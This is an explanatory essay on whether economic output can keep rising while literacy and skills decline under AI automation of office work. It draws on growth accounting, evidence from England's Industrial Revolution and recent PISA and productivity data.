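# Can economic output keep rising while human skills and literacy decline? The effect of automating office work

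## The question, and how economists count skill

Economists call the knowledge and skill of a workforce human capital, and count it as an input to production alongside machines, buildings and hours of work. During the twentieth century, people in rich countries spent longer at school, and human capital and output rose together. Since about 2012, test scores in many of these countries have fallen while output has kept growing. AI now does much of the reading, writing, calculating and programming that employers used to pay office workers to do. The question is whether output can keep rising while people become less skilled, and if so, for how long.

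No single author has made the full case that economic output can keep rising while human skills and literacy decline. Parts of the case appear in growth theory, in essays on the decline of reading and in commentary on AI at work, but these writers seldom cite one another.

### The voices in the debate

The most direct statement that output can rise while skills decline comes from *Are we living in a stupidogenic society?*, an essay by No More Marking, a British company that runs writing assessments for schools. It opens with a grandmother who worked on a London market stall for nearly fifty years and could do sums in her head faster than her grandchild. Supermarkets, with their barcodes and computerised tills, do not need that skill, and they sustain living standards that street markets never could. The essay concludes that handing mental work to machines can make societies "more prosperous,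 more advanced, longer-lived – and less smart". Its evidence that people become less smart is suggestive at best. It cites falling IQ scores among Scandinavian conscripts and findings that people who navigate by GPS form weaker mental maps of their journeys.

Most writing on falling literacy deals less with output. In The Irish Times' *Are we becoming a post-literate society?* (2024), Andreas Schleicher, education director of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, explained that readers at the top levels of its adult literacy test have to tell fact from opinion and cope with ambiguity. Marriott (2025), in *The dawn of the post-literate society*, treated the retreat from books as a reversal of the eighteenth century's reading revolution. The journalist Derek Thompson, in The Argument's *You have 18 months*, worried more about a decline in human thinking than about the rise of thinking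 machines.

The historian Niall Ferguson argues, in the technologist Irving Wladawsky-Berger's summary, that a commercially complex society cannot function without text to keep track of its rules. If that is right, output could not survive a complete loss of literacy. But Ferguson's precedents are ancient civilisations, which had no machines that could read.

Commentary on the workplace is more relevant. In June 2026, Axios' *AI is masking America's "post-literate" workforce* described employees who use AI to complete tasks they may not fully understand. Such workers look productive until they have to judge the AI's answers. There could be many of them, since the literacy charity ProLiteracy estimates that 43 million American adults cannot read, write or do basic maths above a third-grade level (about age nine). Amanda Bergson-Shilcock of the National Skills Coalition told Axios that there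 is a drag on productivity that does not appear in the data, so productivity figures cannot confirm it. The linguist Stephen Reder expects AI to raise the demand for basic skills. He compares it to the calculator, which made sums easier but still required users to understand the problem.

Allison Schrager, an economist and Bloomberg Opinion columnist, accepts that productivity can rise for a while as human capital falls. US labour productivity rose in 2025, but she thinks human capital could still fall if workers' skills don't match new technology. She doubts that a country in that position would do well, because high productivity might still not be enough to pay the government's debts and many people would be underemployed.

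In *The New Cognitive Aristocracy*, another economist, Cyril Hédoin, expects a minority to keep or even improve its literacy, perhaps with AI's help, while the majority loses it. He therefore distrusts average skill as a guide to whether an economy still has the skills it needs.

### The growth-accounting equation

Output means the goods and services an economy produces, measured by gross domestic product (GDP) adjusted for inflation. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. In the United States it grew 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

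Neither figure measures welfare. GDP leaves out the pleasure people get from playing the piano at home, which is one of the skills whose loss No More Marking regrets. The economist Paul Krugman points out that new technology can change where people live and how they work even when it adds little to GDP. Hédoin raises the possibility that his literate minority would make everyone richer and healthier while most people lost the ability to run their own lives. Someone could accept the GDP figures and still think that trade-off was a bad one.

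To separate the contribution of skill from that of machines, economists use growth accounting, a method that Robert Solow and others developed in the 1950s. A slightly simplified version of the equation in Jones (2015), in *The Facts of Economic Growth*, reads:

Y = A · K^α · (hL)^(1−α)

Y is output, K is physical capital such as machines and buildings, L is the amount of labour, and h is skill per worker. A is total factor productivity, a catch-all for whatever else raises output from the same inputs, better technology above all. The number α lies between zero and one and fixes how strongly output responds to capital. Because h multiplies L, doubling everyone's skill has the same effect as doubling the number of workers. For small changes the growth rates simply add up:

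growth of Y = growth of A + α × growth of K + (1 − α) × (growth of h + growth of L)

In competitive markets, 1 − α equals labour's share, the part of the value of output that goes to workers as pay. Suppose that share is 0.6, and that technology, capital and hours together produce growth of 2.0% a year. If skill per worker then falls by 0.5% a year, growth falls by 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 percentage points to 1.7%, so output still rises. To stop growth, skill would have to fall by more than 3% a year, which would halve it in about two decades.

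The loss is larger once firms adjust their investment. Bosler, Daly and colleagues (2016), in *The Outlook for U.S. Labor-Quality Growth*, note that in standard models firms buy equipment in proportion to "effective" labour, meaning hours adjusted for skill. When skill shrinks, firms eventually invest less, and output then falls by the same percentage as skill. In the example, growth would drop to 1.5%.

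The 0.6 is a round number and slightly high for the United States today. Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* gives the official share for the second quarter of 2026 as 52.8%, down from 63.9% in early 2000 and the lowest since the series began in 1947. By the third quarter the share was 1.6% lower than a year before, according to *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), a series in FRED, the Federal Reserve's online database. With a share of 52.8%, the immediate loss in the example would be 0.26 points. The share is an imperfect gauge of how much output depends on human work, because it can also fall when firms gain the power to charge higher prices or pay lower wages.

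### What the statistics count as skill

By this kind of accounting, skill has been a modest source of American growth. Output per hour in private business rose by 2.5% a year between 1948 and 2013. Jones attributes 0.3 percentage points of that to changes in the make-up of the workforce, including longer schooling, and 2.0 points to total factor productivity. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), the workforce's make-up contributed 0.4 points of the 2.2% growth in productivity in 2025. The Bureau's index of that make-up rose by 0.6% in the same year, so American skill has not fallen by the official measure.

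The Bureau sorts hours of work by the workers' age, education and sex, without testing anyone, and gives more weight to groups with higher pay. Such indices use pay because nobody can observe skill directly and pay is considered the best available stand-in. Bosler and colleagues argue that a neurosurgeon earns more than a grocery clerk mainly because the neurosurgeon's work adds more to output. But the method has odd results. The index jumped by 2.8% in 2020, when less-skilled workers lost their jobs in the pandemic, although nobody had become more able. And a graduate who reads worse than a graduate of the same age did twenty years ago goes into the same category. Any resulting loss of output would show up in A, which the economist Moses Abramovitz called the "measure of our ignorance" and which economists calculate as the remainder after counting everything else.

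Other economists start from test scores. In *A new aggregate measure of human capital*, Égert, de la Maisonneuve and Turner (2022) matched adults' results in the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills with the scores that people born in the same years had earned at 15 in PISA, the OECD's school test. They estimated how strongly adult skills were associated with school test scores and with years of schooling. Human capital was three to four times as responsive to test scores as to years of schooling, so an index based on years of schooling could miss most of a decline in what pupils learn.

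Their work also shows that a lasting change in pupils' skills takes almost five decades to reach the whole workforce, because older workers have to retire first. Rising output since 2012 is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because most people now at work left school before the scores began to fall.

### Weak and strong decoupling

Output can decouple from skill in two senses. Under *weak decoupling*, output rises while skill falls, but output would be higher if skill had not fallen. Under *strong decoupling*, output no longer depends on human skill, so a further fall in skill does not reduce it. The table extends the worked example over 40 years, with output and skill both starting at 100.

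| Case | Growth of output per year | Output after 40 years | Skill per worker after 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill stays constant | 2.0% | 221 | 100 |
| Weak decoupling, investment unchanged | 1.7% | 196 | 82 |
| Weak decoupling, investment adjusts | 1.5% | 181 | 82 |
| Strong decoupling | 2.0% | 221 | 82 |

In each of the last three rows, output rises while skill falls. The rows differ in how the economy compares with a hypothetical one in which skill had not declined, which nobody can observe. Evidence that output rose while skill fell is therefore enough to show weak decoupling, provided that skill still matters to output, but it doesn't settle whether there is strong decoupling.

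In *Putting Pandemic Learning Loss in Perspective*, the economist Eric Hanushek (2026) makes the missing comparison for the United States. He expects weak decoupling, in which the economy keeps growing but more slowly than it would have if pupils had kept up the standard of 2013. He estimates that with those skills, GDP would be 6% higher on average for the rest of the century. The present value of the lost output is about three times current GDP, which is $31 trillion. His estimate is based on the historical relation between test scores and growth, which AI might change in either direction. The figure is too high if machines take over the work for which employers wanted literate people, and too low if Reder is right that AI raises the need for basic skills.

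The growth-accounting equation cannot represent strong decoupling. Its exponent on skill is a fixed positive number, so if h shrank towards zero, output would too, however good the machines. For output to stop depending on skill, that exponent has to fall, and economists study the tasks that make up jobs to explain how that might happen.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

A job is a bundle of tasks, and a machine may be able to do only some of them. Schrager gives the example of wealth management, an occupation that many people expect AI to eliminate. Wealth managers write reports and pick stocks, but the successful ones also build relationships with clients and act almost as therapists. If AI took over the reports, they would have time for more clients and might earn more from their social skills.

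In that case AI and the manager's social skills are *complements*, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable. AI and the manager's report-writing are *substitutes*, because one can replace the other. *Automation* means that a machine takes over a task from a person. *Augmentation* means that a person still does the task but a machine helps them do it better, as when software checks a report the manager has written. This difference matters for skill because a manager who still writes reports gets practice.

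*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models both processes. Its inputs are capital, human labour and artificial labour. Artificial labour does tasks as a worker would, but people can own and accumulate it like machinery. The model takes a weighted average of human and artificial labour. The weight on artificial labour is β, the share of tasks that machines have taken over, and the weight on human labour is 1 − β, the share that still needs people. A separate term represents augmentation, which raises what people achieve in the tasks they keep. As β grows, output depends less on human skill, and strong decoupling would be the limiting case in which β reaches one.

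Output figures alone do not show how far that process has gone. In the model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI raises output per worker whether AI complements labour or replaces it. Wages are more informative. Automation raises demand for workers by lowering costs and expanding production, but it also displaces workers from the tasks it takes over. Where AI is a perfect substitute for labour, the displacement effect is larger and the wage falls. In the paper's main case, where AI complements labour, the wage rises more slowly than output, so labour's share declines. A rising wage with a falling labour share would therefore be consistent with an economy that still needs its workers.

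### The argument in steps

Put together, the case for rising output with falling skill runs as follows.

1. Output depends on whether tasks get done, whoever or whatever does them.
2. AI can do a large and growing part of the reading, writing, calculating and programming in office jobs.
3. Once a machine does a task reliably, human skill at that task no longer limits output.
4. People then practise the task less and have less reason to learn it, so their skill falls.
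5. As long as machines add more than the loss of skill subtracts, output rises while skill falls. This is weak decoupling.
6. If machines come to do every task on which output depends, a further fall in skill costs nothing. This is strong decoupling.

The fourth step has the most support in the essays. No More Marking says that daily life once forced people to practise arithmetic and paid them for being even moderately good at it, whereas a person now has to be far better before the skill earns anything. It expects the same to happen to reading and writing. Peter Levine, in *two futures for AI, work, and learning*, adds that if artificial intelligence lowers the market value of human intelligence, students may see little point in studying hard. He thinks this is avoidable, because developers could design their tools for work that people cannot or do not want to do. The fifth step is the arithmetic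 in the worked example. Most of the dispute is about the third and sixth steps, and whether the fifth can hold for long.

One objection concerns supervision, since someone has to notice when a machine fails and take over. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) describes how the more reliable a system becomes, the more it erodes the human abilities needed when it breaks down. If so, the third step fails for any task in which mistakes have serious consequences, because human skill still limits output when the system fails. The paper also cites evidence that weakens the objection. A 2024 meta-analysis of experiments found that people and AI working together often do worse than the better of the two alone, especially where the AI is the stronger partner. Losing a human supervisor who makes the result worse would do little harm.

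Another objection is that automation may leave the next generation of workers less well trained. Much expertise is tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down and which beginners pick up through practice or by working beside an expert. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, models what happens when firms automate the tasks on which beginners learn. Productivity rises at once, while the experienced staff are still there, but later growth may suffer because the next generation has acquired less of their knowledge. On this view, the fifth step can hold for years and then fail, so good productivity figures in the meantime would not show that it will keep holding.

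Declining skill could do the most harm by slowing the production of new knowledge. The worked example lets skill fall while A, total factor productivity, grows as before. But people discover much of what goes into A, and A accounts for 80% of American productivity growth since 1948 in Jones's figures. If a less skilled population has fewer ideas, the loss is well over 0.3 points. Askitas (2025), in *Notes on a World with Generative AI*, describes a related loop in which AI displaces the people whose original writing it learns from, so that both its material and its answers deteriorate. Askitas assumed that language models can only recombine what people have already written. That assumption now looks much weaker, and a year later Levine counted even pure mathematicians among those whose work AI seems to threaten. To the extent that machines can make discoveries themselves, A can keep growing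 without a skilled population, and the sixth step becomes harder to dismiss.

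## England from 1750 to 1850: industrial growth without rising literacy

Between about 1750 and 1850, England became the first country to industrialise, and for much of that time its population's schooling barely improved. It is the earliest case of output growing faster than a measure of average skill.

The growth was clearest in cotton. *Skill Choice and Skill Complementarity in Eighteenth Century England* (Feldman and van der Beek, 2016) reports that English cotton exports averaged about £13,000 a year between 1700 and 1735 and had reached £38,000 by 1745. By 1788 Britain had some 20,000 spinning jennies, hand-worked machines that spun several threads at once, and by the early nineteenth century it was selling cotton cloth even to India. The economy as a whole changed less abruptly. Output per head had been rising since the early seventeenth century, though its growth slowed in the eighteenth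 century before picking up again early in the nineteenth. Because the population was also growing, total output rose faster than output per head.

### What marriage registers reveal about literacy

Nobody tested how well people could read in the eighteenth century, so historians estimate literacy from marriage registers. From 1754, couples who married in the Church of England had to sign the register, and those who could not write made a mark. Historians use the share who signed as the literacy rate. *Estimated illiteracy of men and women in England, 1500-1900* (2018) includes the economic historian David Mitch's yearly estimates for 1754 to 1840, which are based on a random sample of 274 parish registers.

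*Education and Skills during the First Industrial Revolution in England* (de Pleijt, Koschnick and Wallis, 2026) reports from earlier research that roughly one man in ten was literate in 1550, one in four in 1650 and one in two in 1750. The rise then stalled. Between 1750 and 1830 schooling stagnated at best, and in some groups both literacy and school enrolment fell. Official figures quoted in Vincent's *The Modern History of Literacy* show that 32.6% of grooms and 48.9% of brides still could not sign their names in 1841–45. Men were therefore more literate in the 1840s than in 1750. Because literacy in England paused for a long time but did not collapse generally, the case shows more about growth without rising skill than about growth with falling skill.

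The industrial districts had some of the weakest schooling. De Pleijt, Nuvolari and Weisdorf (2016), in *Human Capital Formation during the First Industrial Revolution*, compare Lancashire, the centre of the cotton industry, with its rural neighbour Westmorland. Lancashire had 265 steam engines by 1800 and Westmorland had none, but Westmorland had five times as many schools per person and three times as many pupils. Historians usually attribute the national pause in literacy growth to child labour, which left less time for school, as Yamamoto and Isono explain in a Japanese study of English prison records.

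Signatures are a crude measure, however. They reflect what adults could do years after any schooling, and it is unclear which part of reading and writing they capture. Yamamoto and Isono used prison records because some listed the two abilities separately. Henderson (2025), in *The expansion of basic education during 'deskilling' technological change*, points out that many children never learned to write, and argues that signatures understate human capital, especially in industrial districts. Henderson's alternative is age heaping, the tendency of people with little grasp of numbers to round their age. If Henderson is right, part of the pause is an illusion created by the use of signatures, specifically in the places where output grew fastest.

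### Thirty thousand jobs, coded by skill

Literacy is also a poor measure of skill at work. It ranks a farm labourer who can sign his name as equal to a university professor, though the labourer may never use the ability in his job. *Human Capital Formation from Occupations* (de Pleijt and Weisdorf, 2015) therefore measures skill by occupation. It uses the registers of 26 English parishes between 1550 and 1850, which give the occupations of more than 30,000 men, each counted once. The occupations are coded with HISCLASS, a scheme that grades historical occupations by the education and training they required. A labourer counts as unskilled, a weaver as lower-skilled, a carpenter as medium-skilled and a lawyer as highly skilled.

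The share of the men in unskilled jobs rose from about 20% in the late sixteenth century to 39% in the first half of the nineteenth. This is *deskilling* in the sense that jobs came to need less skill, not that individual workers forgot what they knew. The losses were in the middle of the range, with the medium-skilled share among manual workers falling from 43% around 1700 to 31% around 1850, and the lower-skilled share from 31% to 26%. Skill levels in non-manual work hardly changed.

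The study also brings together figures for other places, which show how uneven the change was.

| Place | Unskilled share, earlier date | Unskilled share, later date |
|---|---|---|
| The 26 parishes | 20% (late 16th century) | 39% (1800–50) |
| London parishes | 8% (1600–49) | 16% (1700–49) |
| Cheshire | 17% (about 1725) | 34% (about 1812) |
| Lancashire | 11% (about 1725) | 10% (about 1812) |
| England as a whole | 29% (1688) | 42% (1841) |

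The apparent fall in skill could be a result of clergymen recording occupations more thoroughly over time. They recorded an occupation for only 13% of men in the first half-century and for 69% in the last. If they had at first noted mainly the better jobs, skill would seem to fall even if it had not. De Pleijt and Weisdorf checked this in the eight largest parishes with records for the whole period, using only years in which at least 95% of men had a recorded occupation. The unskilled share still rose by about 22 percentage points, but in this sample most of the increase came before 1700, well before the factories. De Pleijt and Weisdorf suspect that this timing reflects which parishes happened to have good records in which years.

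The location of the deskilling is harder to explain by mechanization. The chance of having an unskilled job rose by 30 percentage points in farming parishes, 13 points in parishes dominated by shops and handicrafts, and 5 points in industrial parishes, where the rise was too small to distinguish from random variation. Much of England's deskilling therefore happened in farming areas. In Gainsborough, a market town in Lincolnshire, larger farmers and hired hands replaced almost all the smallholders between 1600 and 1750. This raised the share of unskilled men without any machine replacing a craftsman.

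### From the workshop to the factory

Machines replaced craftsmen in some trades. The economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz argued in 1998 that the move from workshops to factories reduced the need for skilled workers. An artisan carried out most of a process and needed years of practice to judge the material and control the tools. A factory divided the process into narrow tasks and built much of the control into the machine, so the worker only had to feed it, watch it and deal with breakages. Women and children could learn this work quickly, and employers paid them less. One of the first spinning mills, which opened in Birmingham in 1741 or 1742, employed ten girls.

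Banbury, a market town in Oxfordshire, shows the effect on the old crafts. Between 1700 and 1850, weavers fell from 9.2% to 5.9% of the men in de Pleijt and Weisdorf's sample, and smiths fell from 4.8% to 2.8%. Within manufacturing, the unskilled share rose from under 2% to nearly 12%. These figures probably miss some of the deskilling, because a job can change while its title stays the same. In the eighteenth century many weavers were craftsmen who worked for themselves, whereas by about 1850 the job was more often done in a factory, by women with less skill. Mobs were attacking spinning jennies by 1768, and in the early nineteenth century the Luddites, bands of artisans, broke machines that threatened their trades.

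But an invention that lowered the skill needed for one job could also create jobs that needed more, because somebody had to build, install and maintain the machines. Goldin and Katz treat this work as a separate part of manufacturing, in which machinery and skilled labour are complements whatever the technology. The historian S. D. Chapman, whom Feldman and van der Beek quote, found that early cotton mills mostly employed unskilled machine-minders but were acutely short of machine builders and millwrights, the craftsmen who built and fitted mill machinery. In Banbury, carpenters, joiners, turners and wrights grew from 11% to 14% of manufacturing workers while weavers and smiths declined.

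### The skilled few

The economic historian Joel Mokyr argues that the Industrial Revolution depended on a highly skilled minority, and that the average worker's education mattered little. He and Ralf Meisenzahl described a group of "tweakers", the engineers, millwrights, clockmakers and instrument makers who made the small improvements needed to make new techniques work. They were among the most skilled 3–5% of the labour force.

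Feldman and van der Beek tested whether invention created demand for such people. Apprenticeship was the usual way to learn a trade. A master taught a boy for about seven years in return for a fee, which the state taxed. In a sample of about 50,000 contracts from the tax registers for 1710 to 1772, they found that one additional invention in a year was followed by about 4% more apprentices the next year. In instrument and machine making, the increase was 16%. Parents apparently chose trades for their sons according to where the work was.

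The registers leave out pauper apprentices and the new cotton trades, where the least skilled jobs were multiplying, and the sample ends before the era of large steam-powered factories. The results are good evidence that early machinery raised the demand for mechanics, but they provide none about how skilled the average factory worker was.

*The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda, 2023) found that the English counties that industrialised between the 1760s and the 1830s had started with low wages and plenty of mechanical skill, especially in metalworking. Literacy explained very little of the difference between counties. This fits Mokyr's account well, but it would also fit if industrialisation required some literacy and every county already had enough.

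### Where the steam engines were

A comparison of steam engine use across 42 counties by de Pleijt, Nuvolari and Weisdorf challenges the deskilling story more directly. They counted the 2,207 engines installed in England by 1800, classified the occupations of 2.6 million men whose children were baptised between 1813 and 1820, and found that counties with more engines had fewer unskilled men.

That alone would not show that steam raised skill, since engineers might have built engines where skilled men already lived. To address this, the study used only the variation in engine numbers that could be predicted from the location of Carboniferous rock. Engines burned coal, which lies near this rock. Because the rock formed some 300 million years ago, the local supply of millwrights could not have affected where it is found. On this estimate, an increase of one standard deviation in steam engines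 lowered the share of unskilled workers by 0.78 standard deviations and raised the share of highly skilled mechanics by 0.91. In a summary for the economics site VoxEU, the researchers estimated that if a county without steam had acquired as many engines per person as the West Riding of Yorkshire, its unskilled share would have fallen by 13 percentage points.

Steam power had no clear effect on the number of schools, on enrolment or on the literacy of either sex, but it did widen the literacy gap between men and women. In Lancashire and the West Riding, male literacy was 20 to 30 percentage points higher than female literacy.

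The geological method relies on the assumption that coal-bearing rock affected men's jobs only through steam engines, but coalfields also had mines and cheap fuel for many other trades. Kelly and colleagues also found that proximity to coal explained little about which counties industrialised, so steam engines may be a poor measure of industrial progress as a whole.

Still, the steam study and the parish study conflict less than they seem to. The steam study compares counties at a single date, while the parish study follows parishes over three centuries. In both, industrial places had fewer unskilled men than farming ones. De Pleijt, Nuvolari and Weisdorf suggest that the typical move was from farm to factory, so a labourer who became a spinner moved up even if spinning needed less skill than a craftsman's work. If so, England could have lost skilled jobs on the land and in old crafts while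 its industrial counties gained them.

### The schools behind the mechanics

In March 2026, De Pleijt, Koschnick and Wallis reopened the question of whether ordinary schooling mattered to industrial growth. Most economic historians had long thought it irrelevant, as Mokyr's skilled few could suggest. The three researchers point out that the pause in literacy followed a great expansion of schooling. The number of endowed primary schools rose from 314 in 1675 to 1,352 in 1750, largely because religious donors wanted to teach the poor. A boy who left such a school at about fourteen could enter a trade that required him to read drawings, keep accounts or calculate.

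To find out whether schools produced craftsmen, researchers combined records of 3,000 schools and 46,000 charitable gifts with 350,000 apprenticeship contracts. A prospering town might attract both schools and apprentices, which makes the effect of schools hard to isolate. Donors chose the parish, but they often left the money in their wills, so the date of the gift depended on when they died. The researchers therefore compared parishes before and after such a gift arrived, including only parishes that received one sooner or later.

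Fifteen to twenty years after a legacy that funded teaching, about 10% more apprentices were entering trades that required reading, writing and arithmetic. Numbers in other trades did not change. Gifts of money or food to the poor had no such effect, which suggests that the teaching mattered and not just the relief to family budgets. The trades requiring these skills included carpentry and clockmaking, but also grocery. The effect was smaller in manufacturing trades alone.

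They also estimated the national effect. About 62% of apprentices after 1786 trained in parishes with an endowed school or educational charity. If these schools and charities gave each parish 10% more apprentices in the literate trades, they raised the national number by about 6% (0.62 × 10%). The share of apprentices in such trades grew by 20–30% over the century, so schooling accounts for roughly a quarter of the growth. The researchers think the true figure is higher, because some pupils came from neighbouring parishes or moved away to train. Areas with new schools also produced about 10% more patents after forty years and 20% more after sixty, although other local changes over so long a period could be responsible.

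Output could grow for a time while schooling stood still, because schools founded during the earlier expansion were still supplying the trades with educated workers. A mechanic at work in 1790 might have gone to a school founded in 1720. Industry in the second half of the century drew on teaching that donors had paid for in the first half, much as an economy today still uses the skills of people who left school decades ago.

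### Machines that needed schooled workers

Later industrial technology made more use of schooling. Goldin and Katz date this change in the United States to the early twentieth century. Electric motors took over much of the carrying and lifting that unskilled men had done, and in industries such as chemicals and oil refining, materials flowed through the plant with little handling. These plants employed fewer labourers, and a larger share of their staff had to read instructions, follow gauges and maintain complicated equipment. Capital and schooling had become complements in production as well as in repair, and economists later found the same pattern with computers.

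The turn was gradual and varied from place to place. Research by Katz and Robert Margo, cited by Feldman and van der Beek, found that the middle of the American skill range shrank between 1850 and the early twentieth century, while white-collar and low-skill jobs grew. Feldman and van der Beek also cite work on merchant ships, where steam replaced able seamen with unskilled engine-room hands but also created the job of ship's engineer. In Prussia, basic education was associated with industrialisation outside textiles even in the nineteenth century. England's experience with cotton may therefore partly reflect how unusually easy cotton was to mechanise with untrained labour.

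By 1913, only about 1% of brides and grooms in England could not sign the marriage register, according to figures Vincent quotes. This rise in literacy had closed the earlier gap between rising output and flat literacy. Employers were not the only cause of the rise, since Parliament had made elementary schooling compulsory in 1880.

### Whose skill counted

English growth before 1850 required a small group of highly skilled workers but not a high average level of skill. Suppose that everyone starts with a skill of 1, and that the 4% of workers who are mechanics and build the country's machines then double their skill while the other 96% lose 5% of theirs. Average skill falls slightly, to 0.992. In the growth-accounting equation, this would be a small loss in h, skill per worker, while the mechanics' contribution would appear in A, total factor productivity, as if it had nothing to do with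 skill.

Output in England therefore rose independently of average schooling, but it still depended on human skill. Weavers' and smiths' knowledge lost much of its value, while millwrights and instrument makers became harder to replace. The latter two groups resemble Cyril Hédoin's literate minority, but most people in England had never had much schooling to lose.

The case is also far from strong decoupling. Parishes with new schools trained more craftsmen, and their areas probably produced more inventions, so England would probably have grown faster if it had kept expanding its schools after 1750. The evidence on wages is less clear. The economic historian Robert Allen found that real wages stagnated in the first half of the nineteenth century while output per worker rose, as one would expect if machines were displacing labour. Kelly and colleagues dispute that living standards stagnated.

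The arrangement lasted because the skilled minority kept training its successors. By the 1790s apprenticeship was declining in many English trades, as larger firms found that narrower jobs needed less training. But the number of apprentices in machine building continued to rise.

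## Rich countries since 2012: test scores fall while output rises

England's output grew for decades while its schooling barely improved. Since about 2012, output in many rich countries has kept growing while the measured skills of their pupils, and of some of their adults, have declined. The evidence is much better than signatures in marriage registers, because researchers test the same abilities every few years and governments publish output figures every quarter.

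### Falling scores at school and among adults

The newest results from PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds, are for 2025. Schleicher reports in *The State of Global Education, according to PISA* that average scores in OECD countries fell by 28 points in reading, 22 in mathematics and 7 in science between 2015 and 2025. About 20 points correspond to a year of learning, so pupils in 2025 were nearly a year and a half behind those of 2015 in reading. Pupils did markedly worse on tasks that required evaluating information, reflecting on it critically or combining several pieces of evidence. More of them also gave fast, wrong answers, which Schleicher calls "hasty reading".

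American school tests show a similar fall. *The Pandemic in Perspective* (Hanushek, 2025) uses the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tests representative samples of pupils in every state. Averaged over reading and mathematics, the scores of eighth-graders, aged about fourteen, peaked in 2013 and had fallen by 0.28 standard deviations (sd) by 2024. The sd is the usual unit for comparing test scores. In a bell-shaped distribution, about two thirds of people score within one sd of the average. PISA's scale originally had an sd of 100 points, so the OECD's 28-point loss in reading was about as large. On a separate American test that has kept the same framework since the 1970s, thirteen-year-olds' reading scores were back at their 1975 level by 2023.

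The results for adults are more mixed, with literacy falling in a large minority of the countries surveyed but not in most. The OECD's *Do Adults Have the Skills They Need to Thrive* compares the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills with the first round, held between 2011 and 2017. Of the 27 countries and economies in both rounds, literacy rose significantly in Finland and Denmark, held steady in 14 and fell in 11. The largest falls were 31 points in Poland, 28 in Lithuania, 23 in Korea and 21 in New Zealand. Numeracy rose in eight places and fell in seven. These comparisons need some caution because the second round used tablets and more digital texts, and the OECD warns that many people in Poland answered in unusual ways.

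Among adults with a university-level education, literacy fell in 13 countries and rose only in Finland. The official American index of workforce skill is not based on tests, so it would not show such changes. The OECD found that people had spent longer in education, but that this had not made up for the loss of skill.

The weakest readers lost the most. In most countries in the adult survey, literacy declined among the lowest-scoring tenth of the population, and in 17 of them the gap between that tenth and the highest-scoring tenth widened. Schleicher reports that the gap between strong and weak pupils is the widest PISA has recorded. In science, the best pupils' scores have been largely stable, while weak pupils often do worse than weak pupils did 20 years ago. About 29% of 15-year-olds in OECD countries are now low performers in all three subjects, up from 25% in 2022. This roughly matches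 Cyril Hédoin's prediction that a minority would keep its skills while the majority lost them, except that the losses so far are concentrated near the bottom.

Generative AI did not start the decline. American eighth-graders lost 0.28 sd, 0.10 of it by 2019 and another 0.14 by the tests of early 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Scores across the OECD were also falling well before 2018. AI may have added to the losses since 2022, for instance if pupils let it do their homework, but researchers cannot separate its effect from others using the test results. Schleicher suggests that screens have displaced deep reading, that fewer young people read for pleasure and that more of them miss school. The pandemic did not help, but the OECD found no simple relation between how long a country closed its schools and how its reading scores changed.

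### American productivity and AI's share in it

American productivity grew by 2.4% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which raised its estimate from 2.1% on 8 December (Reuters, *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, 2026). The economist Chad Syverson, writing for the Economic Innovation Group (2026), a think tank in Washington, calculates that productivity has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, up from about 1.5% a year in the 2010s. If that difference lasted a decade, GDP per person would be 7% higher than otherwise. Productivity would still be growing more slowly than between 1995 and 2004, when it grew by nearly 3% a year.

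Other rich countries have grown more slowly. The OECD's *Foundations for Growth and Competitiveness 2026* (2026) reports that productivity in the G7, a group of seven large rich economies that includes the United States, grew by an average of only 0.6% a year between 2014 and 2023. Outside America, falling scores have mostly coincided with weak growth, which is consistent with the view that losing skills does harm.

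Whether AI explains the American acceleration depends partly on how much firms use it. *Does AI Really Boost Productivity?* (Hazan, 2026) reports that 20% of firms in the European Union use AI, up from 8.7% two years earlier. The share is 52% among large firms and 17% among small ones. Hazan also cites a survey of about 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, which found that the share of firms using AI rose from 61% to 71% between early 2025 and early 2026. Surveys of executives evidently give much higher figures than official surveys of all firms. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports that 41% of American workers used generative AI at work in November 2025, up from 31% a year earlier. Only about 13% of working-age adults used it every day.

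Syverson doubts that AI began the acceleration. Productivity sped up in mid-2022, when investment in AI was still small, and new businesses and job changes had increased at about the same time. Sectors that used more AI tended to contribute more to productivity growth than before, but the correlation was weak enough to be due to chance. Retail was the main exception, with a large gain and little AI. Excluding retail more than doubles the correlation, though Syverson admits that dropping a sector because it doesn't fit is statistically risky.

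*A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, reached a similar result with more detailed data. Productivity grew faster in industries where more firms used AI. AI use accounted for about 19% of the variation in that growth between industries, but less than 3% of the variation in how much each industry added to the national acceleration. For example, manufacturing raised its contribution by more than the information sector did, while using less AI.

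Estimates of AI's total effect differ by a factor of ten. BMO Economics, the research arm of a Canadian bank, finds that most private-sector economists expect generative AI to add 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points a year to American productivity growth, while the AI company Anthropic estimates 1.0 to 1.2 points. Hazan cites growth accounting by Bontadini and colleagues in which software and AI account for half of American productivity growth between 2017 and 2024. Most of those years came before chatbots, so ordinary software must account for much of that half. In the executives' survey, more than 80% of managers had seen no change in their firm's productivity over the previous three years. These findings are going out of date quickly because most use data from early 2026 or before, and AI has become far more capable since.

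AI can also raise GDP without making any office worker more productive. *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026) notes that the investment boom in data centres, hardware and software already affects the GDP figures. Economists disagree about the size of this effect too. Hazan reports that Jan Hatzius, Goldman Sachs's chief economist, put AI investment's contribution to American growth in 2025 at "basically zero".

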